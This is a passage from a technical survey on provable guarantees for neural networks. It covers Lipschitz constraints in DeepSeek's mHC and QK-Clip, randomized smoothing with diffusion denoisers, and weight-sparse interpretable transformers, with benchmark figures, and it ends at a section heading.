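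DeepSeek stops after 20 rounds, so the column sums are only approximately 1. *The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (Li, Sha and Yang, 2026) shows that near the limit, each round multiplies the error by the square of the factor by which H shrinks differences between streams. In the example, each round multiplies the error by (1/3)², or 1/9. For [0.99, 0.01; 0.01, 0.99], the multiplier is 0.98², or about 0.96, so 20 rounds leave about 45% of the error. The method is therefore least accurate for matrices that barely mix the streams.

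In the 27-billion-parameter model, the largest gain fell from about 3,000 to about 1.6. This figure is an average over the tokens of one text, so it doesn't bound the gain on other inputs. In *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, Liu, Zhang and Li (2026) found larger errors in a 28-layer model they trained with mHC. Column sums reached 2.0 in single layers and 3.6 in the product of all layers.

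The norm of the product is still bounded. Each round ends by normalizing the rows, so every row sums to 1 apart from rounding, and multiplying such matrices preserves this property. With four streams, each column has four entries of at most 1, so it sums to at most 4. The norm of the product is therefore at most √(1 · 4) = 2, however many layers there are and however early the procedure stops.

### Results and use in DeepSeek-V4

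Xie and colleagues compared three versions of the 27-billion-parameter model on eight benchmarks. The average score was 53.1 with ordinary residual connections, 56.7 with unconstrained hyper-connections and 57.6 with mHC. Unconstrained hyper-connections beat mHC on only one benchmark, a set of mathematics problems (26.4 vs. 26.0). mHC's advantage in loss over ordinary connections shrank only slightly between 3 and 27 billion parameters. With four streams, mHC added 6.7% to training time, after DeepSeek wrote specialized code to move the wider streams in and out of memory more efficiently.

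*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that uses mHC with the same 20 rounds. Its larger version was trained on 33 trillion tokens and has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 11,000 times as many as the language models in which Newhouse and colleagues enforced Lipschitz bounds. DeepSeek estimated that the model's reasoning trailed the leading models of the time, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, by about three to six months. The model also has a new attention design and a new optimizer, so its scores don't isolate the effect of mHC, but they show that a model with this constraint can come close to the frontier.

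### Limits on attention scores and weights

Developers also limit attention scores, which can grow until they destabilize training. Moonshot AI introduced QK-Clip to control them when it trained Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on another model that uses QK-Clip, explains the procedure. Transformers run several attention computations, called heads, in parallel. After each weight update, QK-Clip checks whether any head's largest score S exceeded a threshold τ. If so, it multiplies the weights that produce that head's queries and the weights that produce its keys by √(τ/S), which brings the score back to near τ. With τ = 100 and S = 400, both sets of weights are halved, and the score falls to 100.

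QK-Clip responds only to scores that occur during training, so an unusual prompt can still produce a higher one. DeepSeek-V4 sets a stronger limit by rescaling queries and keys to a root mean square of 1 just before attention, much as LipsFormer rescales them to a length of about 1. With d entries per vector and the usual division by √d, no score can exceed √d, or about 11 for d = 128, for any prompt. (Learned scale factors can change this limit, but they are fixed after training.) The rescaling can still greatly amplify differences between very short vectors, so limiting the scores doesn't limit how sharply they change with the input.

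Both companies train with Muon and weight decay, which together cap each matrix's norm at 1/λ, as in Newhouse and colleagues' experiments. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) shows that this combination in effect minimizes the loss subject to that cap. Sfyraki and Wang proved that Muon with weight decay is a version of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, as *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) explains. Each step of the algorithm moves the weights part of the way toward a point on the edge of the allowed set, so they never leave the set.

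In practice the limit can be much looser than 1/λ. DeepSeek-V4 multiplies each update by γ√m, where m is the matrix's longer side and γ is a constant, which raises the limit to γ√m/λ. With γ = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, a matrix whose longer side is 4,096 could reach a norm of 128. The product bound for 60 such matrices in a row is about 10¹²⁶.

### Why no certificate follows

Even the mixing step in mHC is not 1-Lipschitz, because the network computes its mixing matrix H from the streams. Sinkhorn normalization limits the norm of H but not how quickly H can change with the input. Suppose two streams hold 10 and −10, and a change of length 0.01 shifts H from [0.5, 0.5; 0.5, 0.5] to [0.6, 0.4; 0.4, 0.6]. Both matrices have norm 1, but the output moves from (0, 0) to about (2, −2), about 280 times as far as the input moved. Attention has the same problem, since its weights also depend on the input.

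The layers' outputs can add further amplification. mHC multiplies them by write weights between 0 and 2 and does not constrain the attention and feed-forward computations that produce them.

DeepSeek-V4 doesn't have a finite Lipschitz constant. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its parameters belong to subnetworks called experts. A router sends each token to the few experts with the highest scores. If two experts are almost tied for the last place, an arbitrarily small change to the token's vector can swap them and make the output jump. Limiting the weights makes the jump smaller, but the ratio of output change to input change is still unbounded. For every token and every layer, a certificate for one prompt would have to either rule out such swaps within the certified radius or bound the effect of every possible swap.

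### Alternatives to the doubly stochastic constraint

Several 2026 papers argue that doubly stochastic matrices restrict mixing too much. In the earlier example, one layer reduced the difference between two streams from 6 to 2, and five more would reduce it to less than 0.01. Li and colleagues prove that with n streams and a smallest entry of δ in H, each layer multiplies the differences between streams by at most 1 − nδ. With four streams and δ = 0.02, at most about 8% of a difference remains after 30 layers, so later layers receive the early layers' output almost entirely through the average of the streams. The only doubly stochastic matrices that avoid this loss entirely are those that reorder the streams without mixing them.

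A model can also avoid the loss by barely mixing. Liu and colleagues found that the matrices in their mHC model had stayed close to the identity, which leaves every stream unchanged. They propose allowing negative entries while keeping the row sums, column sums and spectral norm at 1. For three streams, this permits the matrix

[2/3, 2/3, −1/3; −1/3, 2/3, 2/3; 2/3, −1/3, 2/3],

which mixes all the streams and preserves the length of every vector. The method builds its matrices with the Cayley transform, so the norm limit is exact and needs no repeated normalization. On three models with 0.75 to 1.5 billion parameters, it scored 0.8 to 1.2 points higher than mHC on average.

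*cmHC* (2026) keeps mHC's doubly stochastic constraint but forces some mixing in the first few layers. In one setting with four streams, each new stream takes at least 1% from every old one. Forcing mixing in every layer made the streams too similar and raised the loss in a 48-layer model. With forced mixing only in early layers, a 6-billion-parameter model finished with a loss 0.002 lower than with mHC. The advantage was 0.016 at 300 billion parameters, but that comparison covers only the first 2,000 training steps.

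Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, question whether mixing is needed at all. They trained models with 15 billion parameters and averaged their scores on five benchmarks:

| Connections | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary residual | 52.4 |
| Four streams, mHC mixing | 55.0 |
| Four streams, no mixing | 55.4 |
| Four streams, unconstrained mixing | 56.2 |

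Xie and colleagues attributed most of the benefit of hyper-connections to mixing, but their published ablation doesn't test learned read and write weights without mixing. Zhang and colleagues found that either learned weights or unconstrained mixing is enough to match mHC. They dropped mixing because unconstrained mixing matrices can amplify signals across layers.

The SimpleHC design also has layers share some of their memory access. At the largest width tested, it added 2.4% to training time, compared with 7.0% for mHC. On models with 30 billion parameters, the two scored about the same (63.1 vs. 62.9). In a stress test on a 230-billion-parameter model at ten times the normal learning rate, mHC's gradients spiked to about 1.9 million, while SimpleHC's stayed stable. Tencent's Hy4 preview model also uses parallel streams without mixing.

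Leaving the streams unmixed is the same as fixing H to the identity for every input. The identity has a norm of exactly 1 and requires no normalization. Of the designs for this component, this one takes the least computation and is the easiest to bound.

### What the constraints cost

Constraining the mixing matrix lowers accuracy slightly, if at all. In DeepSeek's comparison, mHC, the constrained version, scored 0.9 points higher than unconstrained mixing, and in Zhang and colleagues' comparison it scored 1.2 points lower. Both constrained and unconstrained mixing beat ordinary residual connections by several points. The constraint keeps most or all of that gain and makes a failed training run less likely, which is why DeepSeek accepted about 7% more training time. So a constraint that also helps training doesn't have to reduce a model's capabilities.

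This argument applies only to constraints no stricter than stable training requires. A gain of 1.6 instead of 1 does not harm training, and training only requires control of the attention scores that actually occur. A certificate needs a limit on every component. These limits must hold for all inputs in the certified set, and their product must stay small. When Newhouse and colleagues enforced such limits on a whole language model, its next-token accuracy fell by nearly half, and developers have no training-related reason to accept a drop that large.

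## Randomized smoothing: certificates for unconstrained networks

Randomized smoothing provides a Lipschitz certificate without limiting a network's weights. It runs an ordinary network on many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. The vote changes slowly with the input, even where the network's own output changes abruptly. Earlier papers had proved loose bounds on how fast the vote can change, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved a tight one.

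### From votes to a radius

The method adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The smoothed classifier's answer is the label that the network gives most often to such copies. To certify an image, the algorithm

1. runs the network on a few noisy copies, such as 100, and notes the most common label,
2. runs it on many fresh copies, such as 100,000, and counts how often that label appears,
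3. uses the count to compute a lower bound p on the label's true share of the vote, with a small allowed chance of error, usually 0.1%, and
4. certifies the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p) if p is above 1/2, and abstains otherwise.

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the certified radius is 1.16.

The proof looks for the network that would lose the most votes when an attacker shifts the image by a distance r. Among all networks that give the label a share of p at the original image, the worst one has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the shift. Moving toward that boundary by r uses up r/σ standard deviations, so the label's share falls to

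Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

In the example, a shift of 0.5 lowers the share from 99% to 91%, and a shift of 1.16 lowers it to 50%. For any other network with the same p, these shifts lower the share no further. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius follows from the vote shares alone.

### Why the architecture doesn't matter

The same result has a Lipschitz form. If p(x) is a label's share of the vote at x, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, however steep the network is, because two nearby images produce almost the same distribution of noisy copies. With σ = 0.5, shifting an image by 0.1 can change any label's share by at most eight percentage points.

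Smoothing therefore constrains inference rather than the architecture. The theorem holds for any function, even a random one, so the certificate remains valid if the network uses attention, switches suddenly between experts or rounds its internal values.

In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) multiplied the norms of the layers in a 110-layer network trained on noisy images and got a Lipschitz bound of about 10 billion. The steepest slope their search found near test images was about 19. A certificate based on the 10 billion bound would be useless, but smoothing doesn't need such a bound. Taking the network's actual slopes into account could enlarge smoothing's certified radii, but Delattre and colleagues could only estimate those slopes, so their larger radii are not guarantees.

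### Getting networks to recognize noisy images

The vote is only useful if the network can classify the noisy copies. On a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, noise with σ = 0.5 typically has a length of 194, more than 160 times the radius of 1.16 that it might certify. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their networks on noisy images.

Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) showed in *Denoised Smoothing* how to certify existing classifiers without retraining them. When they smoothed a standard ImageNet network, they could certify only 4% of images at radius 0.5. Placing a denoiser in front of the network raised this to 33%. They trained the denoiser to restore the image and to preserve the label that the classifier gave the original. They still reached 31% without access to the classifier's weights, by training the denoiser with other networks as stand-ins. They also applied the method to commercial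 image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, so a customer can certify a model without seeing its weights.

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, soon provided much better denoisers. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) showed that a pretrained diffusion model could do the denoising with no extra training. The method matches σ to a noise level in the diffusion model, removes the noise in one step and passes the result to an off-the-shelf classifier. With a 552-million-parameter diffusion model and a 305-million-parameter classifier, it certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, 14 percentage points more than any earlier method.

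Part of the advantage comes from training diffusion models on a full range of noise levels. On CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.5, a denoiser trained this way led to 72.3% accuracy, while one trained only at that noise level led to 60.1%. Removing the noise in one step also worked better than the usual gradual process, which adds noise at each step and introduces details that weren't in the original image.

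At high noise levels, even one-step denoising can turn an image into one of a different class. Two later papers fine-tune the classifier to cope with this in nearly opposite ways. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) discards denoised images that the classifier no longer recognizes, because training on them would teach it wrong associations. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) searches for noise that makes the classifier fail after denoising and trains it on those cases.

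The table shows ImageNet accuracy in percent. Results at each radius use the noise level that works best there, and clean accuracy is for the version used at radius 1.

| Year | Method | Clean | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1 | Certified at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Training on noisy images | 57 | 49 | 37 | 19 |
| 2020 | Custom denoiser | 38 | 33 | 14 | – |
| 2022 | Diffusion denoiser | 77.1 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 29.5 |
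| 2024 | Fine-tuning on recognizable images | 77.0 | 71.9 | 60.1 | 39.4 |
| 2025 | Fine-tuning on the hardest noise | 79 | 74 | 64 | 40 |

Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images, so their 64% has a margin of error of about nine points. The 60.1% from Jang and colleagues is more reliable because it comes from 1,000 images.

### Smoothing against Lipschitz networks

At radius 1 on ImageNet, Jang and colleagues' smoothed classifier has 60.1% certified accuracy, while the largest LipNeXt has 22.4% when trained for that radius. The two models' clean accuracies are 77.0% and 41.0%, respectively. Training data explains some of the gap, since Jang and colleagues started from a classifier pretrained on about two billion captioned images. But the 2019 network, which was trained only on ImageNet and has about 1/80 as many parameters as LipNeXt, still certified 37%.

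Smoothing also leads at small radii. In a November 2026 comparison at a radius of about 36/255, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) certifies 56.1% of ImageNet images with a smoothed ResNet-50, while the version of LipNeXt trained for this radius certifies 41.2%. On CIFAR-10, a fine-tuned version of the diffusion method certifies 65.5% at radius 0.5, while LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at the smaller radius of 0.42.

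In return for its constraints, a Lipschitz network needs only one forward pass to certify a prediction, which Brau and colleagues describe as the least computation currently known for a guarantee. Its certificate is certain if the arithmetic is sound.

### The price of the vote

A finite sample limits the radius even if every copy gets the same label. After n unanimous votes, the lower bound on the label's share is 0.001^(1/n) when the allowed chance of error is 0.1%. With σ = 0.5, this gives the following limits:

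| Noisy copies | Largest radius that a unanimous vote can certify |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.17 |

Beyond a certain point, reaching a larger radius takes less compute with more noise than with more copies, but noise lowers accuracy. The classifier that Carlini and colleagues used scores 88.6% on unmodified images. With smoothing, its clean accuracy was 82.8% at σ = 0.25, 77.1% at σ = 0.5 and 60.0% at σ = 1.

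Certifying one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 noisy copies took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a 2018 graphics card. *RRISE* (2026) puts the total for all 50,000 images in the standard test at over 1,500 processor-hours. Predicting a label without a certificate needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can cause more abstentions by altering images so that two labels are nearly tied.

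Several 2026 papers try to avoid most of the sampling. RRISE trains a second network to predict the outcome of the vote and then calibrates its predictions. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces the network with a linear approximation near each input and calculates the effect of the noise, which makes certification almost ten times faster. It reports far higher certified accuracy than earlier methods against perturbations measured by the sum of absolute changes (ℓ1). On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 3, it reports 81.0%, compared with 29.2% for sampling with the same type of noise. The size of this gain is a reason for caution, because a certificate based on an approximation is sound only if it accounts for the approximation's error.

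Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the certification step to a single noisy copy by accepting a weaker guarantee. They first run the full certificate on a few hundred unlabeled images, then choose a confidence threshold for the one-copy test. The threshold limits false approvals, in which the test accepts an input although an attack has changed its label, to an average of at most 5% of future inputs. On ImageNet at radius 0.14, the total number of passes fell from 2,000 to 51, of which 50 were for choosing the label. Certified accuracy was 48.5%, compared with 56.1% for the full vote. At radius 0.5, the accuracy gap was larger (28.0% vs. 47.6%).

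The 5% limit holds for the worst perturbation of each input, but only on average over the inputs that normally arrive. An attacker who can also choose which images to submit could submit mostly the kinds that wrongly pass the test.

### Errors in the statistics

Even the full vote can produce false certificates. If the chance of error is 0.1% per image, certifying 50,000 images could produce up to 50 false certificates on average. Unlike the risk from rounding errors, this risk has a known size, and taking more samples can make it as small as desired.

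But the risk calculation can be wrong. A second form of the certificate also uses an upper bound on the runner-up's share, which allows it to certify a label with less than half the vote. If the top label has at least 40% and every other label at most 10%, the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.26. Because chance affects which label appears to be the runner-up, a simple version of this method needs bounds that hold for all labels at once, which means 1,000 bounds on ImageNet. Delattre and colleagues report that earlier work incorrectly divided the allowed error as if only two labels mattered. Their correction groups the unlikely labels together, which usually leaves three to five bounds to compute.

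### Small changes to every pixel

Gaussian smoothing certifies ℓ2 distances. An attacker who changes each of d pixel values by ε moves the image an ℓ2 distance of ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius R covers an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. On a 224 × 224 photograph, √d is 388, so an ℓ2 radius of 1 covers changes of about 0.66/255 per value, which is less than one brightness level. Certifying changes of 8/255 would take an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, the noise's standard deviation σ would have to be about 3.2, more than three times the brightness range.

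A sharper analysis of the same votes can't fix this. Cohen and colleagues proved that for every perturbation longer than R, some network with the same vote shares changes its answer. Higher resolution doesn't necessarily make the problem worse, because larger images tolerate more noise. If an image has twice as many pixels along each side, averaging blocks of four pixels halves the noise, so σ and R can double. √d also doubles, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same.

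On CIFAR-10, where √d is only 55, smoothing is competitive with interval training at small radii. An ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of 0.43. Carlini and colleagues reached 63.8% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, with 85.9% clean accuracy, using only CIFAR-10 training data. The best interval-based network in CTBENCH had 64.4% certified accuracy at 2/255 and 78.8% clean accuracy. Interval training is ahead at 8/255, which corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. The best smoothed classifier that Jang and colleagues list has 30.4% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5, compared with 35.4% for interval training.

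### Smoothing text classifiers

Words have no natural Gaussian noise, so smoothing for text randomly changes the text itself. CERT-ED, whose certificates cover edit distance, deletes random tokens. Zargarbashi and colleagues used it on RoBERTa-base, a small transformer that they trained to sort news articles into four topics. The full vote gave these results:

| Token edits | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
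|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 91.0% | 84.7% | 75.2% | 60.3% | 38.2% | 14.5% |

LipsLev, the Lipschitz method for text, certified 38.8% of news articles for one edit, but it counts character edits, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Smoothing let a standard transformer get certificates while keeping high accuracy. The one-copy test, which takes less computation but covers only insertions, certified 66.3% for one inserted token.

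Some certificates for language models cover numerical inputs instead of text. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) adds noise to measurements of network traffic before a language model classifies the traffic. Its certificates cover changes limited in ℓ2 distance, but the attacks in its tests are limited in ℓ∞ distance. According to the paper, surviving those attacks is consistent with the certificates, but the certificates don't cover all of the attacks.

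Free-form answers are harder to certify because a vote needs many copies to give the same answer. Suppose noise leaves each token of a 500-token answer unchanged with 99% probability, independently of the others. Fewer than 1% of the answers would match the original exactly, and no majority would form. A developer could instead certify a yes-or-no judgment, such as whether a filter flags a prompt, but the certificate would show only that a few edits can't change the filter's decision.

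### How much of the cost compute can cover

Smoothing avoids much of the capability loss by using more compute instead. The number of noisy copies per input depends on the noise, the radius and the allowed error, but not on the size of the network, so smoothing multiplies inference compute by the same factor for larger models. Training needs little or no extra compute. But at 2,000 to 100,000 copies per input, certifying every step of a long agent task would be impractical. It is more plausible to smooth a small classifier that checks selected inputs.

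Using more noisy copies doesn't restore the information that the noise removes, but better models can recover some of it, as the rise in clean accuracy at radius 1 from 57% in 2019 to 77% in 2022 shows. Developers can put a better denoiser or classifier straight into a smoothed system, whereas they can't simply reuse a better unconstrained network's weights in a 1-Lipschitz network. But if the noise makes two images with different labels nearly indistinguishable, no model can reliably separate them. Tasks that depend on faint details, or on a single word such as "not", will therefore lose accuracy however much compute is available.

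## Weight-sparse and modular networks built to be analyzed

Weight-sparse and modular networks are designed so that people can understand their internal workings, which randomized smoothing treats as a black box. That understanding could eventually help researchers write specifications. Nobody has managed to define deception in terms of inputs and outputs, but a network might contain an identifiable part that handles it. If that part were small and had few connections to the rest of the network, it would also be easier to prove things about.

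### Why dense networks are hard to read

In an ordinary, or "dense", network, almost all the weights are nonzero. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what algorithm a trained network runs, have long found that single units in dense networks respond to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls a famous unit in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

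The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by letting features share them. Two numbers, for example, can hold three features if each feature has its own direction, 120 degrees from the others:

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87).

When only the first feature is active, measuring along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU removes the negative values, so later layers can tell which feature was active. But the first of the two numbers changes with all three features, so it has no single meaning. Features that are active together also interfere. If the first two are both active, measuring along either of their directions gives 0.5 instead of 1.

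### Keeping one weight in a thousand

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent this sharing by training small transformers in which nearly all weights are zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). A unit with only a few connections can't easily spread a concept over many other units. Xiao and colleagues had used sparse weights to speed up a solver, whereas Gao and colleagues wanted people to be able to read the network.

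After every training step, the method keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. Zeroed weights still receive gradients, so a weight can become nonzero again if an update makes it large enough. Training starts with a dense network and gradually lowers the number of nonzero weights, usually over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The method also limits how many activations are nonzero, typically to one in four at each location.

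Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, a pruning algorithm searched for the smallest part of the network that could do the task alone, called a circuit. It froze everything outside the circuit at its average activation over the training text. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% on the correct token.

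Circuits in the sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with the same overall loss. Removing only a circuit from the network severely damaged performance on that circuit's task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The clearest example closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it:

1. The first feed-forward layer computes two numbers for each token. One is positive for either kind of opening mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
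2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first number as its key and the second as its value.
3. The last token always has a positive query, so the head directs most of its attention to the opening mark.
4. The head copies that mark's value to the last token, where its sign determines which closing mark scores higher.

If the opening mark has an attention score of 8 and 100 other tokens score 0, the mark gets e⁸/(e⁸ + 100), or 97%, of the attention. If the mark's value is 1 when it is double and −1 when it is single, and the other tokens have a value of 0, the head outputs 0.97 for a double mark and −0.97 for a single one. The complete circuit has 12 nodes (units or channels) and 9 connections.

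Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and compares the result with a threshold. Two open brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but among 80 tokens they give 0.025, which is less than the 0.05 from one bracket among 20. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists. Their tests confirmed this failure, which the original task had not revealed, and the same attack worked on dense models of similar ability.

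### Describing single weights

Gao and colleagues traced three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, automated the related task of working out when a given weight matters. They set one weight to zero, find the tokens where the model's predictions change most, and ask a language model to write a short Python function that identifies such tokens. One weight in a model trained on stories, for instance, mattered mainly around speech verbs such as "shouted".

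They then test the function on new text. Restoring the weight only where the function returns "true" must undo at least 75% of the increase in loss caused by removing it, and restoring it only elsewhere must undo at most 25%. If removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010 and restoring it at the marked positions brings the increase down to 0.0002, the function accounts for 80% of the effect. The function may mark at most half of all positions, to exclude vague descriptions.

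The table shows the share of sampled nonzero feed-forward weights whose descriptions held up reliably on ten separate pieces of text. The two story models have the same architecture.

| Model | Weights set to zero | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|---|
| Python model from Gao and colleagues | About 99% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | About 98% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | None | 1.5% |
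| Pythia-70m, a dense language model | None | 0.4% |

Sparsity makes a large difference, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights in both sparse models still failed the test. A successful description also covers only when a weight matters, not everything it does.

### Why weight sparsity takes so much compute

Making a model sparser makes its circuits smaller but worsens its predictions. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights had both a lower loss and smaller circuits. However, Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed this as a challenge in November 2026.

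They estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable capability, in both training and use. Several causes contribute:

- **Chips favor dense blocks.** An H100 processor performs about 989 trillion operations per second in the units that multiply solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion elsewhere. With 1 weight in 1,000 nonzero, a block of 128 by 256 weights contains about 33 useful ones.
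- **Training remains partly dense.** Any zero weight might need to return, so the method computes gradients for all of them. The optimizer also stores running averages for every weight, and the gradual transition from a dense network adds further cost.
- **Many units die.** They stop activating during training, which wastes capacity.

Better software and training methods could remove some of this disadvantage. Some chips already accelerate matrices in which two of every four weights are zero, but this can at most double the speed. Gao and colleagues also argue that special chips can't remove the whole disadvantage, because sending individual weights to the right place takes wiring that dense multiplication doesn't need. They don't estimate how much each cause contributes to the multiplier, so it is unclear how far it could fall. They think such models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities.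 They hope instead to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3 and look for the same mechanisms in larger dense models.

### A readable design at 1.3 billion parameters

Constraining activations instead of weights takes much less compute. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) puts a bottleneck before every feed-forward layer. The bottleneck converts each token's vector into a few active features from a very large dictionary, then back into a vector. The feed-forward layer therefore receives only the information in those features, whereas a dictionary fitted to a finished model may contain features the model doesn't use.

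Storing and loading such a dictionary for every layer would be slow, so the network computes most feature directions from the feature's number. In a vector with d entries, each entry is 1/√d if a chosen subset of the number's binary digits contains an even number of 1s, and −1/√d otherwise. For example, feature 5 is 101 in binary. Its first two digits contain one 1, so an entry based on those digits is −1/√d.

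Mack and colleagues prove that the dot product of any two feature directions is at most 2/√d + 1/d in absolute value, or about 0.045 for d = 2,048. This bound holds by design, but it covers only the geometry of the dictionary. Researchers still need experiments to learn what each feature means and how later layers use it.

The largest version has 1.3 billion parameters, and Mack and colleagues estimate that it takes 8 to 14 times as much compute to train as a dense model of similar capability. Much of the difference comes from extra data, since it trained on 20 billion tokens and the dense model reached a similar loss after 3 billion. At that point, the dense model scored slightly higher on two language tests (38.5% vs. 37.0% on HellaSwag and 31.1% vs. 29.3% on LAMBADA).

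The readable model needed 9.4 times as many tokens as the dense one at 203 million parameters and 6.7 times as many at 1.3 billion. The drop is a hopeful sign for scaling, but the models at the two sizes had somewhat different bottlenecks, and two points can't establish a trend. Even if the ratio stayed at 8 for all sizes, the extra tokens would be a large expense for a frontier developer.

### Reading models that already exist

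Developers could avoid training a competitive sparse model if a sparse model could explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues connect the two with bridges, small translators placed before every attention and feed-forward layer. Each bridge has an encoder that turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that does the reverse. Training penalizes translation errors. It also penalizes differences between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other.

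In one test, Gao and colleagues gave a four-layer dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's quote-type channel to resemble a single mark and used a bridge to translate that change into the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the two models represent some features in corresponding ways, but they don't show that the models run the same algorithm. For frontier models, Gao and colleagues propose training a sparse partner only on a narrow set of inputs, such as those involving deception.

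*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) directly approximates a dense weight matrix W as a product of two sparse matrices, W ≈ AB. Each intermediate value then depends on a few inputs and contributes to a few outputs, so researchers can remove it and measure the effect.

Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in the smallest GPT-2, leaving about 32% as many nonzero weights. The loss was 3.90, and adjusting the remaining weights on 21 million training tokens lowered it to 3.44. A model trained sparse from the start, with the same number of nonzero weights, needed 2.9 billion tokens to reach 3.45. Replacing the matrices therefore produces a sparse model with much less training, but these results don't show that either sparse model matches the original GPT-2. In a model with 27 billion parameters, they replaced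 only one matrix.

Several recent studies suggest that dense models may need less untangling than researchers assumed. Cammarata now argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the early image classifier, and estimates that about 90% of neurons in a 32-billion-parameter language model have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

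These findings are compatible with the low scores for single weights in dense models, because a neuron can have a clear function even if each of its many incoming weights has too small an effect to describe. If the findings hold up, researchers may be able to interpret dense models without needing sparse training.

### What separate modules would let us prove

Sparse connections can also help if they divide a network into modules that a verifier can check one at a time. Suppose module A turns every input in a set X into an output in a set Y, and module B turns everything in Y into an acceptable answer. Proving both statements proves that the whole network gives an acceptable answer for every input in X. With ten unstable ReLUs in each module, the two proofs involve at most 2 · 2¹⁰ = 2,048 cases, compared with up to 2²⁰, or about a million, if the verifier checks the whole network at once.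 After retraining module B, a developer would have to repeat only B's proof.

This works only if Y precisely describes what passes between the modules. In the earlier two-unit network, ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), let module A be the two ReLUs and module B be the subtraction. If Y contains only the range of each ReLU, the best provable lower bound is −1, as with interval bounds. If Y also includes the fact that the first ReLU's output is never smaller than the second's, the lower bound is 0. In a large trained network, someone would have to find such relations, and they may not be simple.

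The learned parts in the sparse circuits are also far from separate. The four main components of the string-closing circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. A proof about the full model would have to bound the effect of the other 32. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and components that Gao and colleagues omitted from their description add another 1,217.

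Splitting a matrix into pieces doesn't necessarily separate its effects either. When Yan and colleagues tested the pieces of their decomposition, those that fed into a nonlinear function often influenced one another's effects, while those that acted after it were mostly uncorrelated.

### Why mixture-of-experts models aren't modular in this sense

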